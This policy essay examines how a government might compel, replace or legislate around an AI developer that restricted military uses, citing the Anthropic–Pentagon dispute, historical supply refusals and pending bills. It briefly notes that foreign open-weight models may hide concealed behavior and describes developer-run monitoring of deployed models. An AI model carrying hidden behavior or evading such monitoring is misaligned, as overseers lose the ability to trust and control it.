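The controls worked against companies that sold packaged software but not against people who gave programs away. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Meanwhile MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export.

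The Clinton administration also tried to use the controls to change what companies built. From the end of 1996 it let them export stronger, 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing "key recovery," a way for investigators to obtain users' keys. Few customers wanted such products, and foreign companies could sell encryption without it. The administration dropped the condition in 1998, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of most retail encryption after a one-time review. An export ban on AI models would similarly become less effective as Chinese open-weight models caught up.

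Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court because he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district judge ruled in 1996 that its source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

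A dispute over computer files for 3-D printed guns took a similar course. After the State Department stopped regulating those exports, the government argued that the publisher's constitutional claims were moot, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). Counting Legion's suit, this is the third case in which officials changed a restriction while someone was challenging it. Whatever their reasons, these changes leave the underlying power untested, and officials can threaten to use it again.

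### Constitutional objections to licensing releases

A law that required a license before any frontier model could be released would face the objection that Bernstein raised. One reply is that a model isn't speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but people don't read a model's weights to learn what its developer thinks. This argument is persuasive for a file of weights but less so for access to a working model, because Mark and Scher accept that the Constitution probably protects text that people write with one. The developer could also argue that its choices about how the model answers are expression.

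Even if releasing a model is protected, a licensing law could survive if it limited officials' discretion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, submit to prompt review by a judge and bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models could meet this kind of test. They think a law that classified AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research, would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

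Lutnick's directive had almost none of these protections. It contained no reasons, no deadline and no conditions for lifting the ban. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Such a statute would also remove the objection that Congress never gave the Commerce Department this power. But Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, and a regulator that takes a year to approve a model would in effect ban it.

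A developer could also claim that officials singled it out. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when the letter arrived, and it said rival models could find the same flaws. The government could answer that Amazon's report was about Fable and that OpenAI had to limit a release too. Because the letter gave no reasons, a judge would have had to infer the motive from other evidence, as Judge Lin did when she ruled on the Pentagon's blacklist.

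## Finding another supplier or building a state-owned one

A sales ban can hurt a developer, but it doesn't give the government the product it wanted. A government that can buy something similar elsewhere loses much less when a developer refuses. The Pentagon had lined up two rival developers for classified work by the day it broke with Anthropic, and by early October 2026 it had reportedly stopped using Claude. Replacing a supplier is harder if every company refuses or only one can do the job. Governments in that position have built their own factories, kept their suppliers' names secret, or negotiated terms that a reluctant company could accept.

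### What the rivals agreed to

The Pentagon had four frontier developers under contract before the dispute began. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). But only Anthropic's Claude ran on classified systems until February 23, 2026, when xAI agreed to supply its Grok models for "all lawful use," according to *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum the next day.

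OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses OpenAI rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two match Anthropic's restrictions. The contract itself is looser, because it allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the system to direct weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. As Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth, no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, so this clause adds little to the Pentagon's own policy.

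The surveillance clause is stronger. A March 2 amendment bars the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. So the Pentagon gave OpenAI a written restriction on one of the two disputed uses a day before Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. But the clause covers only deliberate surveillance, so a foreign intelligence search that happened to include Americans might still be allowed.

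OpenAI relies more on technical controls than on the contract. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs and updates its own monitoring software, and has employees with security clearances working with the users. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't provide. That is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less of one for a weapon that stays connected. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon replaced a developer that had no technical control over its deployed model with one that has quite a lot.

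The Pentagon had wanted a model that refused fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

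Google conceded more when it signed in late April. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which cites The Information. But the contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized the restrictions as "aspirational language." Google had, however, withdrawn from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

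| Developer | Classified agreement | Publicly known restrictions | Who controls the technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February 23 | None | Not public |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended March 2 | No intentional domestic surveillance; human control of weapons where law or policy requires it | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Late April | Surveillance and weapons language, but no veto | Google, which must help change them on request |

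On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Besides the three developers, they included the chipmaker Nvidia, three cloud companies and Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model. Warren complained that the Pentagon had not shown Congress the terms, and cited a news report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Each new supplier made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude, so the deals put pressure on Anthropic even if nobody intended that.

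### Seven months to replace Claude

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products was September 1. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, an intelligence analysis system that Palantir runs for the military, had switched months earlier. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by October 5, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The replacement took about seven months and slightly overran the deadline.

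Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, and Sankar's company had carried out much of the replacement, so both had reasons to call it a success. The Pentagon has not published a comparison of the models on the same tasks.

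One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the rival models. But it shows that adding suppliers to a platform doesn't by itself give employees the features private customers have.

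Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. Claude had been the only model on classified systems, so even an adequate replacement needed months of installation and testing. With several models already in place, officials could move work between them much faster, and a refusal by any one developer would matter less.

A government can have a good replacement for a company's ordinary product but none for its newest one. In the spring, agencies still wanted Anthropic's Mythos for finding security flaws, while the Pentagon was moving its other work away from the company.

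### The armor plant of 1916

Having more than one supplier doesn't help a government if the suppliers act together. In the 1890s the US Navy could buy battleship armor from only two American companies, Carnegie and Bethlehem. In 1897 Congress capped the price at $300 a ton. Both companies refused to sell at that price, although Bethlehem had earlier sold armor to Russia for $249 a ton. Three battleships went without armor until Congress raised the cap to $400 the next year.

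By 1913 Midvale had become a third supplier, but all three companies submitted identical bids for one ship's armor. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress for a government plant. As Congress moved towards approving it in 1916, Bethlehem offered to accept whatever price the Federal Trade Commission considered fair. Congress authorized the plant anyway, with a budget of $11 million.

The Navy broke ground on the armor works in South Charleston, West Virginia, in August 1917, but the plant was still unfinished when the First World War ended 15 months later. It closed in the early 1920s, after the Washington Naval Treaty stopped most battleship construction. When the Navy reopened the site for the Second World War, it hired private companies to run it. Still, the plan to build the plant had led Bethlehem to make a large concession before construction began.

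A threat to build a government AI laboratory would put less pressure on Anthropic than a similar threat put on the steelmakers. The steelmakers wanted the Navy's business but objected to the price it offered, so a new competitor would have hurt them. Anthropic objected to two uses of its product and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The steelmakers also knew that a competent engineer could copy their process, but few people outside the leading AI developers have trained a frontier model.

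### DuPont and the atomic monopoly

In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, asked the chemical company DuPont to build and operate the plants that would make plutonium. DuPont's executives were reluctant because they knew little about nuclear reactions and feared failure or a disastrous accident. They also remembered that critics had called the company a "merchant of death" in the 1930s for its profits from the First World War.

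Groves persuaded DuPont with terms that addressed these worries. The government paid the company's costs and protected it against liability. DuPont took a fee of one dollar, gave up any patents and planned to leave the business after the war. The first plutonium reached the Los Alamos laboratory in February 1945, about 26 months after the company agreed. General Electric took over the plants in 1946.

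A developer that withholds a model because of its dangers might care more about safeguards than money. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules for a US government project to build AI that matches people at all cognitive work. A board with legal authority from Congress would approve or block new training runs, technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and dissenting employees would have a formal process for resolving their concerns. Anthropic might find such a project easier to join than an ordinary military contract. However, the rules would not address its objection to mass surveillance, which concerns how the government uses a model, even when the model works well.

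The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices, and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. It took three years from the summer of 1942 to the first test. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the program under a civilian commission and gave the government ownership of nearly all fissile material and the plants that made it. The act also restricted private patents and automatically made much nuclear information secret, but the Soviet Union still tested its own bomb in 1949.

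Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 because it wanted private companies to invest in nuclear power. Companies could then own reactors under license, but they couldn't own the fuel until 1964. A government monopoly on AI would be far more disruptive. When the nuclear monopoly was created in 1946, no one had a business that depended on plutonium, and the government already owned the plants that made it. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI models that private companies own.

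### Drugs for executions

American states had the legal authority to carry out death sentences but lost the ability to buy the drugs. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped making it. The company had planned to move production to Italy, but could not give the Italian authorities the guarantee they wanted that the drug would not be used in executions. States switched to pentobarbital, and in July its Danish maker, Lundbeck, told distributors not to supply prisons that carried out executions. The European Union restricted exports of such drugs that December. In 2016 Pfizer tightened its controls, which closed the last open-market source of approved drugs.

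Many states responded by passing laws that hid the identity of their suppliers and by buying pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Arizona paid $1.5 million for a supply in 2020. Other states tried midazolam, a sedative that is a poor substitute for an anesthetic. In 2014, executions with it took 43 minutes in Oklahoma and almost two hours in Arizona. Some states authorized other methods. Utah brought back the firing squad as a backup in 2015, and Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024.

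The delays could be long. South Carolina went 13 years without an execution, from 2011 to 2024. It passed a secrecy law in May 2023 and about four months later announced that it had pentobarbital. Publicity had apparently been a bigger obstacle than the law or the price. Secrecy might also help a government buy AI, because a developer that fears its customers' or employees' reaction would be more willing to sign a secret agreement. The Pentagon has named the AI companies it has agreements with but has disclosed few details of those agreements.

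Secrecy works only if someone can make the product. A pharmacist can mix pentobarbital from a known formula, but nobody can reproduce a frontier model that way. If the leading developers all refused the same military use, the government would have to use a weaker model, as some states switched to midazolam. The agreements that xAI, OpenAI and Google signed make such a refusal look unlikely.

### Starlink in Ukraine

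SpaceX turned on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to communicate and guide drones. That September the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Reuters later reported that he had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that month. SpaceX disputed the report. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink to control drones.

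No rival could replace Starlink quickly, because SpaceX had already launched more than 3,000 satellites and building a competing network would have taken years. In September 2022, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep funding the service in Ukraine, which it expected to cost almost $400 million over the next year. In June 2023, about nine months after the dispute over Crimea, the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, reportedly worth $23 million. According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, SpaceX also gave the US military control over some Starlink services so that Musk would not have to decide where they worked.

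SpaceX is a more cooperative supplier today, but its owner once restricted a military service in wartime. SpaceX now owns xAI, which supplies one of the Pentagon's replacements for Claude. An "all lawful use" clause would give the Pentagon grounds to sue if he did it again, but the Pentagon would still need a copy of the model or another supplier ready to keep the system running.

### Three possible state substitutes

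If no acceptable company will sell to a government, it could run an open-weight model, pay for its own laboratory, or combine the country's leading developers and computing power in one project. The table gives rough estimates for each option, assuming that each advanced chip costs $30,000. The laboratory estimate adds the same amount again for buildings, networks and power equipment. The staff numbers and most of the timelines are guesses.

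| | Open-weight model | Government laboratory | Central national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $48 million in chips for 100 copies | $6 billion for a large data center, plus staff | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 |
| Time until useful | Weeks to months | Two to three years | Several years, or less if existing teams join |
| Staff | Dozens of engineers | Several hundred researchers and engineers | Thousands, mostly from private developers |
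| Chips | 1,600 | 100,000 | Tens of millions |
| Main weakness | Trails the best closed models | May be outdated when it opens | Needs the people who refused |

An open-weight model is by far the cheapest option. Running 100 copies of a large model would take 1,600 chips, at 16 chips per copy. But the leading open-weight models come from companies in a rival country, and testers can't easily rule out hidden behavior in them. An American alternative would remove that worry. DW describes Reflection as a maker of powerful open-source AI, which may explain why the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company even though it had no public model.

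A government laboratory would have to train its own model. Grogan estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019 and $500 million training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. He also cites research finding that the cost of training leading models multiplies by about 2.4 each year. At that rate, a training run costs almost 14 times as much after three years, so a laboratory with a fixed budget large enough to compete when Congress approved it could be far behind by the time it opened.

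Grogan thinks these costs are unnecessary, because the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on a model that matched one of OpenAI's in early 2025. That figure excludes earlier research and the cost of buying the chips. The figure is more encouraging for a government that would be satisfied with last year's capabilities than for one that wants the best model available.

The United States already has national laboratories with experience of secret work. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory write that the security agencies have "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" for many important defense needs. They blame a shortage of computing infrastructure and slow procurement. They recommend closer partnerships with private developers rather than proposing that the laboratories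 compete with them, which would leave the government exposed if a developer refused again.

Private companies also build faster. In 2024 xAI assembled a data center with 100,000 chips in about four months. A federal agency would first have to get funding from Congress and take bids from contractors. Hiring would be difficult too, since ordinary civil service salaries are capped just below $200,000 and leading AI researchers can earn millions. The contractors that run most of the national laboratories can pay more, but probably not millions.

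Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, shows how large a national project might have to be. He projects that a leading training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 computing operations. An H100 chip can usefully perform about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so in 116 days, or 10 million seconds, it performs 4 × 10^21. The run would therefore need

2 × 10^29 ÷ (4 × 10^21) = 50 million chips

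or fewer chips of a faster kind. Belfield expects such a data center to draw 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, and to require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He made the projection in 2024 on the assumption that larger training runs would keep producing better models. If cheaper methods work as well, a state project would need less money, but so would its competitors.

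Belfield favors a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies over a purely American project. Several countries could share the cost, and he thinks a partnership would be more legitimate and less open to misuse. He says building the institutions he proposes could take years or decades, which is too slow to help an official facing a refusal this year.

The quickest way to get enough chips would be to take them from existing users. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that no one else could train a frontier model, though private developers would keep their companies. She notes that the legality of this is contested, and it would depend on the act's little-used allocation power.

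### Whether the state takes control of every decisive technology

Some writers expect governments to take control of AI whatever developers want. Grogan argues that governments have gained authority over every technology with both civilian and military uses that has changed the balance of power between states. The argument is strong for AI, because a government that thought one model could decide a war would not let a private company choose whether the military could use it, especially if a rival state had something similar. Companies may also need the state's protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which found that without government help it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI.

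But "authority" can mean much less than ownership. Governments own most nuclear weapons plants, but private companies build military aircraft, satellites and computers, and governments control those companies through contracts and export rules. The American government lost most of its control over encryption in the 1990s, even though encryption matters greatly in war. These examples suggest that states try hard to secure their own supply of an important technology but often let private companies own it.

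Another difference is that AI is privately funded, whereas the government paid for the plutonium plants from the beginning because no private company would have built them. Anthropic's spending commitments alone are about 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's prices. A state project would have to match such sums, buy the companies out or use one of the seizure powers.

Competition makes state ownership less necessary. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon could choose among several developers, and it accepted small differences in their terms because it wanted more than one supplier. That could change if one company moved so far ahead that its rivals could not catch up within a few months. Buying from a competitor would then no longer be an adequate answer to a refusal, so officials would have a stronger reason to take control of the leading company.

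Models also lose their advantage much faster than weapons do. The type of bomb tested in July 1945 was still formidable five years later, so three years of work could give the government a lasting advantage. A national AI project would have to retain its researchers and keep producing better models for as long as private or foreign developers did.

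## Legislating before the next refusal

Congress granted most of the president's existing powers with factories, mines or telephone lines in mind, but it could write a law about AI models before the next dispute. Such a law might require developers to supply the government, or it might instead limit what agencies do with the models or protect developers that refuse.

### What only a legislature can do

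A statute could explicitly authorize the government to order access to a model or a copy of its weights. That would settle most doubts about using the Defense Production Act or the surviving seizure laws against a developer. Congress could also set aside money to pay for the order, which a president can't do alone.

Congress can limit the government's own use of AI more firmly than a contract or an internal policy can. Anthropic's contract restricted only Claude, so the Pentagon could avoid its terms by switching to another company's model. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons from every supplier, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive its review process for an urgent military need (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A statute would apply to every supplier's model, and only Congress could repeal it.

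Congress can also protect suppliers that refuse. Under the 1973 Church Amendment, a hospital that accepts certain federal health funds doesn't have to perform abortions or sterilizations that conflict with its religious beliefs or moral convictions. Congress could similarly declare that a supplier's openly stated limits on use don't make it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still buy elsewhere, but it could no longer rely on the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" to keep the supplier out of other firms' defense work.

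### Laws that name one company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish identifiable people or groups without a trial. That ban could apply if Congress, angry at a company's refusal, aimed a law at that company. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom congressmen had accused of subversion.

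Two more recent rulings treat excluding a company from government business differently from cutting off someone's salary. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The company sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the law in 2018. The court asked whether the ban resembled a traditional punishment, whether it reasonably served some other purpose, and whether the record showed that legislators meant to punish. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer, and the Russian government might exploit that access with or without the company's help. Congress could therefore act on the risk without proving that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. Kaspersky said its federal licenses were worth less than $54,000.

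Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, challenged a broader law. The defense bill for fiscal 2019 barred agencies from buying its equipment and from contracting with companies that use it as a substantial part of their systems, even for work unrelated to the government. A federal judge in Texas upheld the law in 2020, partly because Huawei could still sell to private customers in the United States. Congress thus lawfully imposed a contractor ban similar to the one Hegseth tried to impose on Anthropic without a statute, although his covered all business with the company.

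These cases suggest that Congress could exclude an AI developer by name if it had a real security reason. But Kaspersky and Huawei were foreign companies exposed to pressure from rival governments. Croxton notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) that officials more typically apply the supply chain label to companies suspected of ties to such governments. If legislators attacked an American developer for its public criticism and then banned it, they would give a judge evidence that they meant to punish it.

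Neither ruling addresses whether Congress could order one named company to supply a product. Paying the company fairly would make the order look less like a punishment, and a law that covered every developer of a certain kind would mostly avoid that problem.

### The wiretap law of 1994

Congress has already made the phone industry build wiretapping capabilities for the government. In the early 1990s, the FBI worried that digital switches and mobile phones would defeat its wiretaps. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires phone companies to be able to isolate one customer's calls, identify the numbers involved and deliver both to investigators who have legal authority. They must do this without alerting the customer or exposing other people's calls.

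The companies won several protections in return. Law enforcement agencies can't require "any specific design" of equipment or stop a company from adopting a new technology. Industry groups write the technical standards, and a company that follows them is in compliance. If someone complains that a standard is deficient, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can replace it.

Congress authorized $500 million to modify equipment that companies had installed by the start of 1995. For newer equipment, a company can ask the FCC to find that compliance is not "reasonably achievable." If the FCC agrees, the government must pay the extra cost or treat the company as compliant.

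The law exempts "information services," such as email, and requires a phone company to decrypt a message only if the company supplied the encryption and has the key. A judge can enforce the law only if investigators have no reasonable alternative and the company can reasonably comply. The judge can then fine the company up to $10,000 a day.

Carriers originally had four years to comply with the main requirements. The FBI and the industry argued over the standard, and the FCC postponed the October 1998 deadline to June 2000. That August the D.C. Circuit threw out four features the FBI had wanted because the FCC had not adequately justified them. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband and many internet phone services and set a deadline of May 2007, more than twelve years after Congress passed the law.

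CALEA made wiretapping a standard function of American phone networks, but it also gave spies a target. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had broken into the networks of several carriers and might have reached the systems they use to answer wiretap requests. A law that made developers keep a less restricted model ready for the government would create a similar target.

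The phone companies objected mainly to the cost and the technical details, since they had helped with lawful wiretaps for decades. Money and a flexible standard could meet those objections, but they would do less to satisfy a developer that objects to how the government will use its product.

### Designing a duty to supply

The table sets one possible duty for AI developers beside the rules for phone companies.

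| Question | Phone companies | One possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Phone networks, later broadband | Models already supplied to an outside customer |
| What triggers it? | A standing duty to have the capability, plus legal authority for each wiretap | A specific need that no available model meets |
| Who certifies the need? | Usually a judge, for each wiretap | A department head, after another agency runs tests |
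| Who pays? | The government, for older equipment and unreasonable costs | The government, at the market price |
| Who reviews it? | The FCC and the courts | A judge, before any transfer of weights |
| Does it include modification? | Yes, but agencies can't dictate a design | Contract terms, but not retraining |
| Can the company withdraw? | An older law makes some carriers get FCC permission to end a service | Yes, after six months' notice |

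Limiting the duty to models with outside customers sets a clear line, but it could discourage developers from sharing models with partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because sharing would expose the models to government orders. Congress could exempt models shared only for safety testing or defensive work, but those may be the models that agencies want most. A threshold based on training computation would also cover withheld models, but it would go out of date as training became more efficient, and exceeding it wouldn't show that an agency needed the model.

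The trigger for an order should therefore depend on the task. Suppose an agency needs a model that finds 80 percent of the flaws planted in a test network. If the best open-weight model finds 60 percent and a willing supplier's model finds 78, the agency has a reasonable substitute and should leave the refusing developer alone. If the willing supplier's model finds only 40 percent, the case for an order is much stronger. Because such gaps can close within months, an order should expire after perhaps six months unless the agency repeats the tests.

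The officials who want the model shouldn't run those tests, because they have a stake in the result. The FBI had such a stake in the Apple case, as did Emil Michael in the dispute with Anthropic. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, could do the testing, and a department head could sign the certification and answer to Congress for it.

A withheld model has no market price, so Congress could borrow the payment rule for secret inventions, under which an agency may immediately pay 75 percent of what it estimates it owes. If the agency valued a year's access at $40 million, the developer would receive $30 million right away. If a court later valued it at $60 million, the government would owe another $30 million. Congress should also specify in the statute who pays if the model hurts someone. Without such a rule, the developer might have to bear the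 cost, as the makers of Agent Orange did.

The timing of judicial review should depend on whether a mistake can be undone. An urgent order for access to a model could take effect while a judge considers it, because the developer can cut off access if it wins in court. A judge should rule before the developer hands over a copy of the weights, since nobody can reliably take it back.

CALEA forces companies to modify their products, but it is an imperfect precedent for ordering a developer to retrain a model. An engineer can test a wiretap function by making a phone call, and no test of a retrained model is that simple. Congress could let the government override some contract terms and leave retraining to voluntary agreements. If Congress did include retraining, the law would at least have to specify the result in advance and provide payment for failed attempts made in good faith.

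A developer might withdraw its model to escape the duty, as Apple withdrew encrypted backups in Britain. A mild remedy would be to copy drug law, which normally requires makers of certain important drugs to give the Food and Drug Administration six months' notice before they stop production, but doesn't let the agency make them continue. Six months would have covered most of the time the Pentagon needed to replace Claude. Congress could go further and require a developer to leave a copy of the weights with a third party, which would release it to the government if the developer withdrew. That would keep the old version running, but no law could make the developer's engineers stay to improve it.

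### Bills in Congress

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would narrow Title I of the Defense Production Act. Currently, a president can use Title I whenever he considers an order "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. The bill would let him use it only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 on April 15, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service.

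The new condition would protect developers less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and often keep them in force for years. President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors were still renewing it a decade later. A president could plausibly use that emergency to demand a model that finds security flaws, but would have more trouble using it to remove Anthropic's restriction on domestic surveillance.

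The defense bill is a more likely route for AI legislation because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text for fiscal 2027 on December 8, which both chambers still had to approve. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and a pilot program for tools that protect the data in AI systems.

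The House's summer draft gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and required it to identify which commanders are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, as saying the military had used AI heavily to plan strikes in Iran and would now need "some kind of governance" for such planning systems as well.

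The Senate draft was more detailed. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft didn't address the Pentagon's power to waive its review process. They also warned in July that the final wording could differ substantially from both drafts.

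The drafts' contract provisions mostly aimed to help the Pentagon buy and use AI. A list of sections from the House Armed Services Committee includes a framework for deploying models quickly and a program for reporting AI incidents. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both chambers made "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. Such rights normally let the government modify a contractor's software and share it for official work. If they covered model weights, the Pentagon would have permission to adapt a model without the developer's consent. But the Senate version didn't say how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers, and AI developers mostly sell access as a commercial service.

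A separate bipartisan bill would make the Pentagon set reporting requirements and issue voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Reports on how models behave in use could help officials notice problems, but they wouldn't settle which uses are allowed.

Domestic surveillance gets more attention in separate bills than in the defense drafts. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI for surveillance of Americans, nuclear launches and most fully autonomous weapons. According to Gizmodo, Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require that a human commander have the final say over autonomous weapons, that detailed records be kept and that whistleblowers be protected. The *AI Guardrails Act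 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office proposes banning three uses, the first of which is nuclear launch. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) lists AI surveillance that raises Fourth Amendment or privacy concerns among the risks to address.

After passing a law, the government would still have to implement it and keep it up to date. The defense bill for fiscal 2026 ordered a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but gave officials until June 2027 to develop it and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. The Pentagon replaced Claude in far less time. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a powerful model that a small group uses. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after a year or two, to force Congress to update them. But if Congress failed to agree,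 the military could be left without those rules.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then dies and must be reintroduced. The new majority will be friendlier to bills like Gillibrand's and Schiff's, but President Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Attaching the limits to the defense bill would improve their chances. Congress overrode Trump's veto of an earlier defense bill on January 1, 2021, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

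### Who should decide

Thayer, the lawyer who supported the government in the Anthropic case, argues that decisions about war belong to "those most accountable to the American people." Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company whose products are part of military systems can also do more harm by objecting than one that never sold to the military. Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea shows that one executive's judgment can affect a battle.

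Thayer makes a good argument for settling the terms before a model goes into use, but a weaker one for forcing a company to supply one, because he accepts that a company may decline the government's business. He also assumes that accountable officials have made the decision, but Hegseth set the "any lawful use" policy in a memorandum, and Congress had not voted on either disputed use. Voters also can't punish officials for surveillance they don't know about.

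Civil liberties groups defend refusal as a check on abuse. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), which the Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined, argues that Anthropic's safeguards express its values and that protecting them would protect all Americans. It cites the Senate's 1976 investigation of illegal spying by intelligence agencies. In a later example, USA Today reported in 2006 that the phone company Qwest had refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order.

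But the agency got records from other companies, and the program continued for years. One company's refusal protects few people if its rivals agree, as three AI developers did in 2026. A developer may also refuse a lawful use that would save lives. Anthropic also had no reliable way to detect a violation. Its refusal had more effect through the publicity it drew. OpenAI got a stronger surveillance clause within days of the dispute, and senators introduced bills on the same two uses.

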